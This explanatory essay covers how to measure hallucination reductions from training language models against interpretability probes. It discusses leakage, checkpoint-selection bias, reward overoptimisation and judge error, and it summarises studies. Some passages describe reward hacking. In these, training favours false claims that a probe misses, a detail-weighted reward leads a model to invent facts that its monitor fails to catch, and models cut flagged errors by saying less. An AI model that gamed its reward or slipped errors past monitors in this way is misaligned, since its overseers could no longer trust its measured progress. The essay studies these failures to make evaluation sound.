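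Xie and colleagues kept two separate sets of labelled answers. They used the first for static evaluation, which tests how well the probe agrees with GPT-4o on a fixed collection of answers. It contained two answers to each of 1,500 questions, split into 1,000 questions for training, 200 for development and 300 for testing. Both answers to a question always went into the same part. For reinforcement learning, they fitted another probe on 450 labelled answers and used 50 more to choose its settings. They do not state whether those 500 answers came from the 1,600 prompts used to train the model, so the reward curves may have the problem in the third row of the table. Such an overlap would not bias the final scores, which come from 100 reserved prompts graded by GPT-4o.

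Cross-fitting, a technique from statistics, is a middle way. It lets the model train on the labelled prompts, but never with rewards from a probe that has seen the labels for the same prompt. In the example, it would work like this:

1. Divide the 2,000 probe-training prompts into five folds of 400, keeping each subject group in one fold.
2. Fit five probes, each on the 1,600 prompts in four of the folds.
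3. Add all 2,000 prompts to the model-training set, which now has 10,000.
4. When the model answers a prompt from one of the folds, compute the reward with the probe that was not fitted on that fold. For the other 8,000 prompts, use the average of the five probes.

The model regains a fifth of its possible training prompts, and the judge does not have to label anything extra. Fitting five probes instead of one takes little extra computation. The probes will differ slightly, so the same answer might score 0.70 with one and 0.74 with another. This makes little difference if the training method compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, because the same probe scores all of them. The differences matter more with a fixed threshold, such as flagging every claim above 0.7, so researchers should first check each probe's scores on the validation prompts.

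Cross-fitting does not separate the prompts completely. The labels in the first fold help to fit the other four probes. Rewards from those probes change the model, which later answers prompts from the first fold. This influence is weak compared with direct sharing. The held-out prompts are in none of the folds, since the model trains on every fold.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages. The obvious choice is the one with the largest reduction in hallucination. This is a problem if the same prompts are used to choose the checkpoint and to calculate the published reduction.

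Suppose there are ten checkpoints, all equally good, and each one truly reduces hallucinations by 10 per cent. A finite set of prompts measures each reduction with a random error, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Some checkpoints will look better than 10 per cent and others worse, and the best-looking one is best only by luck. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the largest of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winner is therefore expected to show

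$$10 + 1.54 \times 1.5 \approx 12.3 \text{ per cent.}$$

Nearly a fifth of the apparent gain from training would come from the choice of candidate alone. A team that tries several learning rates and reward formulas can easily have 100 candidates, for which the same calculation gives 13.8 per cent.

In practice the errors are not independent, because all the checkpoints answer the same prompts. If those prompts happen to suit the trained model, every checkpoint looks better by a similar amount, and this has no effect on which one wins. Only the part of the error that differs between checkpoints adds to the bias. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that takes this into account. For the best of $K$ candidates it comes to

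$$\text{expected excess} = \kappa_K \, \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

where $e$ is the standard deviation of the unshared errors, $s$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, such as the 1.54 for ten draws.

Hu and Tang studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better. The candidates shared about half of the variance in their errors. Checkpoints from a single training run may share even more, but if they share half, the winner among the ten equal checkpoints would show 11.6 per cent instead of 12.3.

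The formula also shows that choosing a checkpoint is worthwhile. Suppose the true differences between the ten checkpoints have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the unshared errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The winner will appear to be 3.8 points better than the average checkpoint, of which about 2.5 points are real and 1.4 are luck. The team should keep the winner, but it needs new prompts to measure how good that checkpoint is.

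Small sets and repeated use make the bias much worse. Hu and Tang scored each new instruction on a selection set that they reused throughout, and on 600 held-out items. With 16 items in the selection set, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher there than on the held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did no better than keeping whichever version scored higher.

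The same thing happens on public leaderboards, where the choice is among models from different developers. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high. Their estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, is 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. They also show that the bias among closely matched models shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

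Researchers should therefore use the development prompts to choose the checkpoint and everything else, and leave the held-out prompts unused until all the choices are final. Xie and colleagues followed this rule in their static evaluation. They fitted a probe at each of the 28 layers of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, picked the layer and the threshold on the development questions, and only then scored the held-out ones. They picked layer 16, which scored 0.833 on the held-out questions. If they had picked the layer on the held-out questions, they would have chosen layer 18 and reported its score of 0.841. The difference is small, probably because probes at neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes.

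They were apparently less strict when they chose a probe for reinforcement learning. They trained a model with each of four probes, built on language models of different sizes, and selected the 1.7-billion-parameter probe because it produced the best trained model. That model scored 0.643 on the 100 reserved prompts, and they seem to have used the same prompts to choose the probe. The published confidence interval, from 0.573 to 0.708, implies a standard error of about 0.034. If the four probes were equally good and the errors independent, picking the best would inflate its score by about 0.035 on average. The actual inflation is probably smaller, since the errors are not independent and the probes do seem to differ. It barely affects the improvement over the untrained model, which scored 0.232, but it makes the lead of only 0.049 over a model trained with a much larger judge more doubtful.

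A held-out set also loses its value if a team looks at the result, adjusts the training and tests again, because the set has then become a second development set. A team with no unused prompts left can still estimate the bias. Xu and colleagues do so by repeatedly drawing random samples of the tasks, ranking the models on each sample and measuring how far the winner's score on that sample exceeds its score on all the tasks. They checked this correction by ranking the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

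Testing on new prompts removes the average bias, but a single result can still be imprecise. When Hu and Tang measured gains on 64 items that had played no part in the selection, the estimates were right on average, but individual ones were off by about 6 points. An error that large would obscure a reduction of 10 per cent. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, it would be about 1.5 points with 1,000 held-out prompts.

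## Why can a probe's score improve when hallucinations do not fall?

Held-out prompts are of little use if the probe that supplied the rewards also grades the test answers. Training pushes a model towards answers that the probe scores well. Those answers may be more accurate, or they may contain false claims that the probe tends to miss, and the score improves either way. A model has overfitted to a measurement when the score used for training improves but an independent check does not confirm the improvement. New prompts alone don't reveal this, because the probe makes the same kinds of mistake on them.

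### The probe's rate and the true rate

Suppose the probe flags a share $P$ of the claims in a model's answers, while the share that really are hallucinations is $H$. The probe's error is the difference between them, $E = P - H$, so $P = H + E$. Writing this once for the base model ($B$) and once for the trained model ($T$), and subtracting, gives

$$P_T - P_B = (H_T - H_B) + (E_T - E_B)$$

A probe's error is its estimate minus the true hallucination rate, so the change in its estimate equals the change in the true rate plus the change in the error. A probe that is wrong by the same amount before and after training still measures the change correctly. If training changes the error, the estimate can fall even when the true rate does not.

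Nobody knows the true hallucination rate, so in practice researchers use the judge's rate instead, even though it contains errors. Suppose the probe's rate falls from 25 to 10 per cent during training, while the judge's rate falls from 25 to 21 per cent. The probe's rate has dropped by 15 points, of which 4 are a real improvement and 11 are a change in the probe's error. In relative terms, the probe's rate has fallen by 60 per cent and the judge's by 16 per cent.

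Here is one way this could come about, with invented counts for 1,000 claims from each model:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| False claims, according to the judge | 250 | 210 |
| False claims that the probe flags | 175 | 53 |
| True claims that the probe flags | 75 | 47 |
| All claims that the probe flags | 250 | 100 |

The probe and the judge give the same hallucination rate for the base model only because the probe's errors cancel out, with 75 hallucinations missed and 75 true claims wrongly flagged. After training, the probe misses 157 hallucinations and wrongly flags 47 true claims, so its count of hallucinations is 110 too low. Its recall, the share of hallucinations it flags, has fallen from 70 per cent to 25 per cent.

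A probe that had kept its original accuracy would have flagged 70 per cent of the 210 false claims and 10 per cent of the 790 true ones. That makes 226 flags, a reduction of just under 10 per cent, compared with the judge's 16 per cent. A stable probe understates the relative reduction because it still flags some true claims after the model improves. Its flags could have fallen to 100 only if the trained model had made no false claims. It is therefore normal for the probe to show a somewhat smaller reduction than the judge, but if it shows a much larger one, it has probably become less accurate on the trained model's answers.

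### How training changes the error

One cause is that reinforcement learning can reward answers whose false claims the probe misses. Suppose a model writes two answers to the same prompt, each with 60 claims, 15 of them false, and the probe flags 12 claims in the first answer and 8 in the second. The second answer gets a higher reward, although it is no more accurate. Whatever made the probe miss more of its false claims will become more common in later answers.

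The strength of this effect depends on how large the probe's errors are compared with the real differences between answers. If the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of $s$, the probe's errors have a standard deviation of $e$, and the two are independent and normally distributed, then the expected share of a high-scoring answer's advantage that comes from error is

$$\frac{e^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

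This share is a fifth when the errors are half as large as the real differences, and half when they are the same size. It may also grow during training, since the answers to a prompt become more alike in quality once the model has made the easy improvements.

Choosing the best of ten checkpoints inflates a score for the same statistical reason, but a checkpoint that was lucky on one set of prompts loses its advantage on the next. A model that has learned to make the kind of claim a probe misses, however, can do so for any prompt.

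Training with a poor enough grader can make a model hallucinate more. In an earlier version of their project, Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma using its own written grades as the reward instead of the probes' scores. The trained model hallucinated more than the original, which they attributed to Gemma being poor at telling good interventions from bad ones. They didn't repeat the experiment with their final method because of the cost.

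The other cause is that training makes the model's answers less like those researchers used to fit the probe. A probe fitted on the base model's answers is tuned to that model's typical mistakes and phrasing. The trained model may write longer sentences, include other kinds of detail or make different mistakes. The probe can then lose accuracy even if its score was not used in training, for instance because a reward for style changed the answers. If the probe reads the activations of the model being trained, these change too, so the same text can get different scores at different points in training. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the base model makes the score depend only on the text.

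### The proxy and gold curves

Researchers met the same problem earlier with reward models, which are language models trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). In their synthetic set-up, a fixed reward model, called the gold model, replaced human annotators. They trained a language model to score well with a second reward model, the proxy, and tracked its scores from both reward models as it moved away from its starting point.

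They measured this movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the trained model's output probabilities differ from the original's. It is zero when the two models are identical. Writing $d$ for its square root, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. (Generating many answers and keeping the best one gives a curve of a different form.) The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

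The gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the derivative of the formula is zero. It falls back to zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, at which point $d$ is $e$ times its value at the peak. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7 and returns to zero when $d$ is 7.4.

$\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed smoothly with proxy size, so Gao and colleagues could predict the gold score that a given proxy would reach. They also tried an obvious remedy, penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point. At any given distance from that point, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score.

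The formula also fits methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaced the gold score with a model's win rate in comparisons judged by GPT-4. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic fit.

These results concern human preferences, and the constants for a hallucination probe could be very different. Someone training against a probe cannot tell from the proxy score where the gold score peaks. To find the best checkpoint, they need some judged answers to the development prompts at intervals during training.

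The falling part of the curve is also an extreme case. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage at which a higher proxy reward means a lower true reward. The model whose judged rate fell from 25 to 21 per cent improved, so it may not have reached that stage, but the probe still overstates its improvement almost fourfold.

### Four cells

A team can separate overfitting to the measurement from overfitting to prompts by having both models answer a sample of training prompts and all the held-out prompts. The probe and the judge then grade the same answers, with the probe's threshold fixed in advance. This produces four relative reductions, here with invented figures:

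| | Reduction according to the probe | Reduction according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 60% | 30% |
| Held-out prompts | 55% | 12% |

The probe and the judge differ by 30 points on the training prompts and 43 points on the held-out prompts, which shows overfitting to the measurement. The improvement measured by the judge is also 18 points larger on the training prompts than on the held-out prompts, which are new prompts of the same kind. This shows overfitting to the training prompts. The best estimate of the reduction in hallucinations on new prompts is 12 per cent.

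A team with only a probe would see only the left-hand column. It could truthfully report a reduction of 60 per cent on the training prompts and 55 per cent on unseen prompts. Readers would conclude that nearly all of the improvement generalises, but that would be true only of the probe's score.

How the 48-point gap between the best and worst figures splits between the two kinds of overfitting depends on which change we make first. If we switch from probe to judge first, the measurement accounts for 30 points and the prompts for 18. If we switch from training to held-out prompts first, the prompts account for 5 points and the measurement for 43. The four figures are more informative than either split.

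Other results would need different remedies. If the probe's figures were 60 and 58 per cent and the judge's were 20 and 19, the prompts would not be the problem, and the team should improve the probe or stop training sooner. If the probe's figures were 29 and 11 and the judge's were 30 and 12, the probe would agree closely with the judge, and the team should try training on more varied prompts.

If the team used the same prompts to train the probe and the model, the first row of the table will probably make the probe look more accurate than it is, and the held-out row will better show how inaccurate the measurement has become.

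### A probe that did not reduce hallucination

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) set up training that made a model hallucinate more, then tried to prevent the increase. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to write one-paragraph biographies of famous people. The reward combined correctness (the share of claims supported by the opening of the person's Wikipedia article), detail (the number of claims, up to 15) and writing quality. Detail counted double, so the model could increase its reward by adding invented facts.

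The experiments used 1,496 prompts for training, a separate set of 160 for fitting and calibrating monitors, and 373 for testing. The monitors were probes or language-model judges that flagged suspect answers during training. Every version ran ten times with different random seeds.

Without a monitor, the average reward on the test prompts rose from 1.26 to 2.42, while the average correctness score fell from 0.23 to 0.11. No probe was involved at this point, but the reward diverged from the truth in the same way that a probe's score can.

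Wong and colleagues then added a probe fitted on Obeso and colleagues' hallucination labels, using the 160 biography prompts only to set its threshold. The first version reduced the reward for answers that the probe flagged. The improved version used a lower threshold and easier training prompts, and dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. They also tried a judge in place of the probe, first as a simple penalty and then with a lower threshold, easier prompts and a more capable judge.

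| | Detail | Correctness | Change in hallucinating answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | |
| Trained without a monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | (baseline) |
| First probe penalty | 0.93 | 0.10 | No reduction |
| Improved probe version | 0.88 | 0.11 | −9 points |
| First judge penalty | 0.93 | 0.09 | No reduction |
| Improved judge penalty | 0.40 | 0.32 | −86.2 points |

The last column gives the change in the share of hallucinating answers compared with training without a monitor, not the change in the number of false claims. Wong and colleagues class a whole answer as hallucinating if its correctness is below 0.20 and its detail is above 0.70. The paper prints the changes with percentage signs, but they must be percentage points, because it describes the 86.2 as full suppression, and a relative reduction of 86.2 per cent would leave some hallucinating answers.

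Under this definition, the share of answers classed as hallucinating can fall even if the claims are no more accurate. This may have happened with the improved probe version. Average correctness was 0.11 with or without it, while average detail fell from 0.96 to 0.88, so some answers may no longer count as hallucinating only because they make fewer claims. The improved judge penalty, by contrast, raised correctness above its level before training.

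The probe's low recall during training helps explain its poor result. At the threshold used in the improved version, it flagged 68 per cent of the hallucinating answers in the labelled calibration data, but only about 30 per cent of those that emerged during training. It also flagged 32 per cent of the acceptable answers in the calibration data. If that rate held during training, the probe was flagging good and bad answers about equally often, so its flags gave almost no information about which answers were hallucinating.

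A team that relied on the 68 per cent figure would have expected a much better result. The figure was accurate for the answers used in calibration, but the model soon began writing different answers.

### Probes that stayed useful

Prasad and colleagues got better results, including the headline 58 per cent reduction, with probes that ran on a frozen copy of the original Gemma during training. Their classification probe had an AUC of 0.94 on validation prompts, meaning that it had a 94 per cent chance of rating a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true claim. At test time, in answers with interventions inserted, 85 per cent of the claims the same probe flagged were hallucinations (its precision), and it caught 56 per cent of the hallucinations in the text (its recall).

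The figures 0.94 and 0.56 measure different things, so the gap between them does not show a drop in performance. AUC summarises how well the probe ranks claims across all thresholds, while precision and recall describe its results at a single threshold, here a fairly strict 0.7. Unlike AUC, precision also depends on how common hallucinations are.

A rough calculation shows that the figures are compatible. Assume that the probe's scores for true and false claims follow two normal curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.94. A threshold that catches 56 per cent of the hallucinations would then wrongly flag about 2 per cent of the true claims. About 16 per cent of the claims in these answers were hallucinations, so the precision would be

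$$\frac{0.56 \times 0.16}{0.56 \times 0.16 + 0.02 \times 0.84} \approx 0.84$$

which is almost exactly what Prasad and colleagues measured. Real scores need not follow normal curves, but a recall of 0.56 is no evidence in itself that the probe had deteriorated.

The test conditions also differed from those in validation. In validation, the probe read the original model's activations and scored claims that Gemini had marked. At test time, it read the trained model's activations and the localisation probe marked the claims, so any hallucination the localisation probe missed lowered recall. The test prompts also came from four subjects instead of the full range.

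A fairer comparison uses the same test prompts, threshold and procedure for both models. Dividing the hallucinations caught by the hallucinations present, using the published averages, gives the probe's recall:

| | Untrained Gemma | Trained Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without insertions | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Answers with interventions inserted | 0.62 | 0.56 |

In ordinary answers, the probe was nearly as accurate after training as before, with precision falling only from about 0.90 to 0.88. But recall fell in answers that contained the trained model's own interventions. These answers least resemble the ones Prasad and colleagues fitted the probe on, which may explain the drop. The hallucinations that remain in them may also be harder to detect.

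The same averages fill in the held-out row of the four-cell table for answers without insertions. The classification probe flagged roughly 12.1 claims per answer from the untrained model and 10.8 from the trained model, a reduction of about 10 per cent, which matches the judge's result. There is no sign that the probe overstated the improvement on these prompts.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classification probe's score was never a reward, so training did not favour ordinary answers that the probe misjudged. Training could favour answers that the correction and retraction probes misjudged, since those probes supplied the rewards.

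Gemini's grades on the held-out prompts suggest that these two probes also remained useful. When Gemma wrote one intervention for each hallucination that the classification probe caught, and inserted none of them, it fixed or properly retracted 17 per cent of those hallucinations before training and 52 per cent after. It had learned to write repairs that both Gemini and the probes accepted. Finding out whether the probes exaggerated the gain would require comparing their average scores for the same interventions before and after training.

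The reward probes could also still help choose between interventions. When they selected from 32 candidates written by the trained model, the share fixed rose from 17 to 23 per cent, and the total share fixed or retracted rose from 52 to 55 per cent. The total was 55 per cent whether the probes ran on the trained model's activations or the original's, so a developer doesn't need to keep the original in memory just to run the probes.

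Prasad and colleagues credit the frozen copy and the checks that kept the interventions natural, and they accept that longer training might change the outcome. The biography experiment doesn't settle whether they are right about the frozen copy. Wong and colleagues ran their probe on the model in training, but their probe was also much weaker from the start, with an AUC of 0.68 on biographies, and it was opposed by a reward that gave double credit for detail. Any of these differences could explain why one probe helped and the other did not.

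A study of a different problem suggests that training can work even with a weak probe. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to introduce bugs into software so that a second model could practise fixing them. A bug counted as useful if the second model fixed it in one or two of three attempts. Running those attempts during training would have been too slow, so they used a probe on a frozen copy of the bug-writing model to predict the result. The probe's accuracy, averaged over useful and useless bugs, was only 59 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

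Wolf and colleagues used separate software projects to train the probe, train the model and test the result, and did not use the probe's score in the evaluation. The second model had to attempt every bug in the test. On 11 projects that neither the probe nor the model had seen, the share of useful bugs rose from 9.8 to 19.6 per cent. On the projects used to train the model, it rose from 21.8 to 26.6 per cent. The result comes from a single training run. It is also not entirely independent confirmation of the method, because Watts also worked on *Features as Rewards*.

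Training against the probe also made the model's tasks less varied, which the share of useful tasks does not measure. In another experiment, the model wrote short programming puzzles. The share of useful puzzles doubled from 10 to 20 per cent, but the share on the most common topic rose from 32 to 74 per cent. When Wolf and colleagues used the lower of two probes' scores as the reward, the topic share fell only to 69 per cent, and the share of useful puzzles fell to 17 per cent.

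## How far can the judge's verdict be trusted?

A judge is a better check on training than the probe that supplied the rewards, as long as the judge's mistakes are unrelated to that training. In *Features as Rewards* they are related, because Prasad and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro both to label the probes' training data and to grade the test. If Gemini makes the same kind of mistake both times, the mistake can look like an improvement.

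### One grader for training and testing

Suppose Gemini cannot find an obscure but real journal article, so it labels the citation "not supported". A probe fitted on many such labels will flag similar citations on new prompts. The trained model then withdraws those citations, and Gemini, which still cannot find the articles, grades the withdrawals as correct. The system gets credit for casting doubt on true information. Held-out prompts do not reveal this problem, just as they do not reveal a probe's errors.

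A lenient grader can cause the same problem. In one answer, Gemma attributed a finding about cancer cells to "Weinberg et al. (2010)", which Gemini judged inaccurate. Gemma's correction replaced the citation with a general claim that numerous studies support the link, and Gemini graded this as a fix. A stricter grader might have accepted only a real study. If the grader accepts vague replacements when it labels the training data, training rewards vagueness, and the same grader then counts the vague claims as accurate in the test.

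The risk is greatest for the 13 points of the 58 per cent reduction that come from repairs, because the rewards imitated Gemini's grades for repairs. The other 45 points depend on Gemini's labels for claims, which training never used as rewards. The model therefore had no direct incentive to exploit Gemini's mistakes about ordinary claims, though it may have learned to do so indirectly.

Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that most of their labels are "internally consistent by construction". They respond with a manual audit of more than 500 randomly sampled examples, covering both fact-checking and the grading of repairs. The sample included ambiguous claims, text full of citations and claims that depended on distant parts of an answer. For each example, they repeated the fact-check with their own web searches and checked whether Gemini's label and explanation fitted the context.

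An audit like this would probably have caught gross errors. But the paper does not report how often the auditors disagreed with Gemini, so Gemini's error rate could be 1 per cent or 15 per cent. It also does not report how many of the audited examples came from the trained model's answers, and the auditors apparently saw Gemini's verdict while forming their own. Checking each claim twice, as was done for the probe data, removes random errors, but a systematic error will usually appear both times.

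### What the judge's errors do to a reduction

A judge's sensitivity ($\mathrm{Se}$) is the share of hallucinations that it labels as hallucinations, which is the same thing as recall. Its specificity ($\mathrm{Sp}$) is the share of other claims that it correctly passes. If a share $h$ of the claims are hallucinations, the judge will report a rate of

$$r = \mathrm{Se}\cdot h + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-h)$$

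The first term counts the hallucinations it catches, and the second counts its false alarms.

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and training reduces the true hallucination rate from 25 to 20 per cent, the measured rate will be 0.90 × 25 + 0.05 × 75 = 26.25 per cent for the base model and 0.90 × 20 + 0.05 × 80 = 22 per cent for the trained model. The true relative reduction is 20 per cent, but the measured one is about 16 per cent.

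False alarms cause all of this shortfall. A judge that missed a tenth of the hallucinations but never raised a false alarm would report rates of 22.5 and 18 per cent, which is still a 20 per cent reduction. So, like a stable probe, a judge with the same error rates for both models can understate the relative reduction but not overstate it, if it does better than guessing.

The comparison can mislead if the judge's error rates differ between the models. Suppose training leaves the true rate at 25 per cent but makes false claims harder for the judge to detect, so its sensitivity drops to 0.75 on the trained model's answers. The measured rate is then 0.75 × 25 + 0.05 × 75 = 22.5 per cent, which looks like a 14 per cent reduction.

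Solving the formula for $h$ gives the true rate:

$$h = \frac{r-(1-\mathrm{Sp})}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}$$

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from a sample that humans have also labelled. They define both terms for correct answers instead of false ones, so what they call sensitivity is called specificity here, and vice versa. In the first example, the correction turns 26.25 and 22 per cent back into 25 and 20 per cent.

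The same arithmetic applies to *Features as Rewards*, where the judged hallucination rate without inserted corrections fell from 27.6 to 24.9 per cent of claims, a relative reduction of about 10 per cent. If Gemini's sensitivity were 0.90 and its specificity 0.95 for both models, the true reduction would be about 12 per cent. But if training had left the true hallucination rate unchanged, the same two figures would result if Gemini's sensitivity were 0.90 for the original model and 0.80 for the trained one.

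The larger reduction with inserted corrections is harder to attribute to judge error. Gemini labelled about 16 per cent of the claims in those answers as hallucinations. If the true rate were unchanged, its sensitivity would have to fall to about 0.47 to produce that figure. Sensitivity could fall somewhat, because Gemini reads a false claim alongside its correction and may be less likely to label it a hallucination, but a fall that large is hard to believe.

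Nobody has published Gemini's sensitivity and specificity for this task. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on a related one. Each model had to say whether a passage contained a hallucination. The hallucinations were errors planted in factual passages, such as a shifted date or an invented detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at about 84 per cent accuracy. Most of the others scored between 50 and 70 per cent, and guessing would score 50. The models were even worse at locating and correcting the errors.

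Web search helped in those tests but did not solve the problem. The tests involved finding a planted error somewhere in a passage, which is a different task from looking up one claim at a time, so the figures are a poor guide to the exact error rates of a judge like the one in *Features as Rewards*. They still make it unwise to assume that its errors are negligible.

Qiu and colleagues also found that stronger models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, often answered "uncertain" when asked about invented people and things. Such a judge will move claims from "not supported" to "insufficient information", so the count of unsupported claims will fall even though the answers haven't changed. A comparison between two models should therefore use the same version of the same judge for both, and report the number of undecidable claims alongside the number of hallucinations.

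### A second judge

The easiest safeguard is to have a judge from another developer grade the same held-out answers. For *Features as Rewards*, the searches needed to grade them all would cost only about $450. The base and trained models' answers to the 999 test prompts contain about 127,000 claims, and the estimate assumes one search per batch of ten claims, at the price of $35 per thousand searches that Prasad and colleagues quote.

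Some studies already use different judges for training and testing. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with rewards from the larger Qwen3-32B, which checked each whole answer for contradictions with retrieved web pages. For the test, they used two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 to extract individual claims and GPT-4.1-mini to check them. The average hallucination rate on two sets of prompts for long answers fell from 61.9 to 37.5 per cent, a relative reduction of 39 per cent. Because the test judges came from a different developer and followed a different procedure, this result is much less likely to come from a quirk of the training judge.

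Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, made a smaller change. They trained with their own fast version of VeriScore, a fact-checking procedure that extracts claims and searches the web for evidence, and used the original version for the final test. They call this "partial evidence" that the model did not simply overfit to one judge. "Partial" seems right, since both versions follow the same method and probably share its weaknesses.

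Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B, the model that Prasad and colleagues trained, with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult benchmark with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but a judge from Mistral put it 12.7 points behind and a judge from Google put it 11.5 points behind. Their errors were similar because both judges graded Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's.

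That is an extreme case. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by Youden's $J$ (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is zero when the verdicts carry no information. On Gemma's biology answers, $J$ was only 0.09 for one judge and 0.18 for the other. A judge that searches the web should do far better on most factual claims, and two versions of the same model probably resemble each other more than Gemma resembles Qwen. Still, if a second judge confirms a reduction, that only rules out errors peculiar to the first judge, not errors the two share.

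### Human labels for both models

People can check for shared errors by labelling a random sample of claims from both models. The team should shuffle the two models' claims and hide which model wrote each one and what the judge decided, so that annotators' expectations don't influence the labels. Hiding the model is harder when answers contain inserted corrections, because an opening such as "actually, let me check that" reveals which model wrote the answer. Annotators should also read some complete answers, since the judge may have failed to extract some false claims.

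The sample must include claims that the judge passed. Checking only flagged claims would measure the judge's precision but miss a fall in its sensitivity. In the example where sensitivity drops from 0.90 to 0.75 and the true rate stays at 25 per cent, about 3.4 per cent of the passed claims are false for the base model and 8.1 per cent for the trained model. A random sample of 650 claims from each model would include roughly 500 passed ones, among which annotators should find about 17 false claims for the base model and 40 for the trained model. If the claims come from different answers, a gap that wide would usually be distinguishable from chance. The 1,300 labels required are under three times the size of Prasad and colleagues' audit.

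Measuring the judge's error rates once, on the base model's answers, and applying the correction to both models saves labels, but the correction may be wrong for the trained model. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the mix of true and false claims changes, provided that the judge's errors depend only on whether a claim is true. Training may break this condition by favouring false claims that are harder for the judge to catch.

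When the condition fails, the correction increases the error. In the example with no true improvement, the judge's measured rate for the trained model is 22.5 per cent. Correcting this with the base model's error rates gives (22.5 − 5) / 0.85 = 20.6 per cent, so the false reduction grows from 14 to 18 per cent. Using the trained model's own sensitivity of 0.75 gives the correct rate, (22.5 − 5) / 0.70 = 25 per cent. Fiedler found the same effect in the biology comparison. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates moved the estimates from about 12 points in the wrong direction to 33 points in the wrong direction with one judge and 22 with the other.

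Measuring the error rates separately for each model removes this bias, but the results can be very imprecise when the judge is poor, because the formula divides by $J$. Prediction-powered inference copes better. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for a lucky or unlucky sample:

$$\hat h = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat r_{\text{all}} - \hat r_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar y$ is the hallucination rate that humans find in the labelled sample, $\hat r_{\text{sample}}$ is the rate the judge finds in the same claims, and $\hat r_{\text{all}}$ is the rate it finds in all of that model's test claims. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how informative the judge is. The estimate is most precise when $\lambda$ is roughly $h(1-h)J/[r(1-r)]$, which is 0.75 for the judge with a sensitivity of 0.75.

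Suppose humans find hallucinations in 24 per cent of the sampled claims, while the judge flags 21.5 per cent of the sample and 22.5 per cent of all the claims. The sample seems to contain slightly fewer hallucinations than the full set, so with $\lambda = 0.75$ the estimate rises to 24 + 0.75 × 1 = 24.75 per cent. If the judge were useless, $\lambda$ would be zero and the estimate would use only the human labels.

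Lee and colleagues object that this method can be biased if the labelled sample differs from the test data. Labelling a random sample of each model's own test answers avoids that problem. In Fiedler's mathematics comparison, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the method's estimate of the difference was within about a point of the truth for both judges. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at about 14 points, when it was actually 4.8. A team with a judge this poor would need a better judge or many more human labels.

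Even with a reasonable judge, small samples are too imprecise to measure small effects. Lee and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate with an interval 10 points wide takes about 200 human labels when the judge has error rates of 10 and 30 per cent. Hallucination in Gemma's own answers, without inserted corrections, fell by 2.7 points.

### Has the model just learned to say less?

Even a perfect judge would only count false claims, and a model can make fewer of those by giving less information. The table shows invented averages per prompt for a base model and four ways training might change it.

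| What the model does | Claims | Hallucinations | Hallucinations per claim | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60 | 15 | 25% | 45 |
| Writes a third less of everything | 40 | 10 | 25% | 30 |
| Refuses the hardest fifth of the prompts | 48 | 9.6 | 20% | 38.4 |
| Replaces doubtful details with safe generalities | 60 | 9 | 15% | 51 |
| Leaves out only false claims | 50 | 5 | 10% | 45 |

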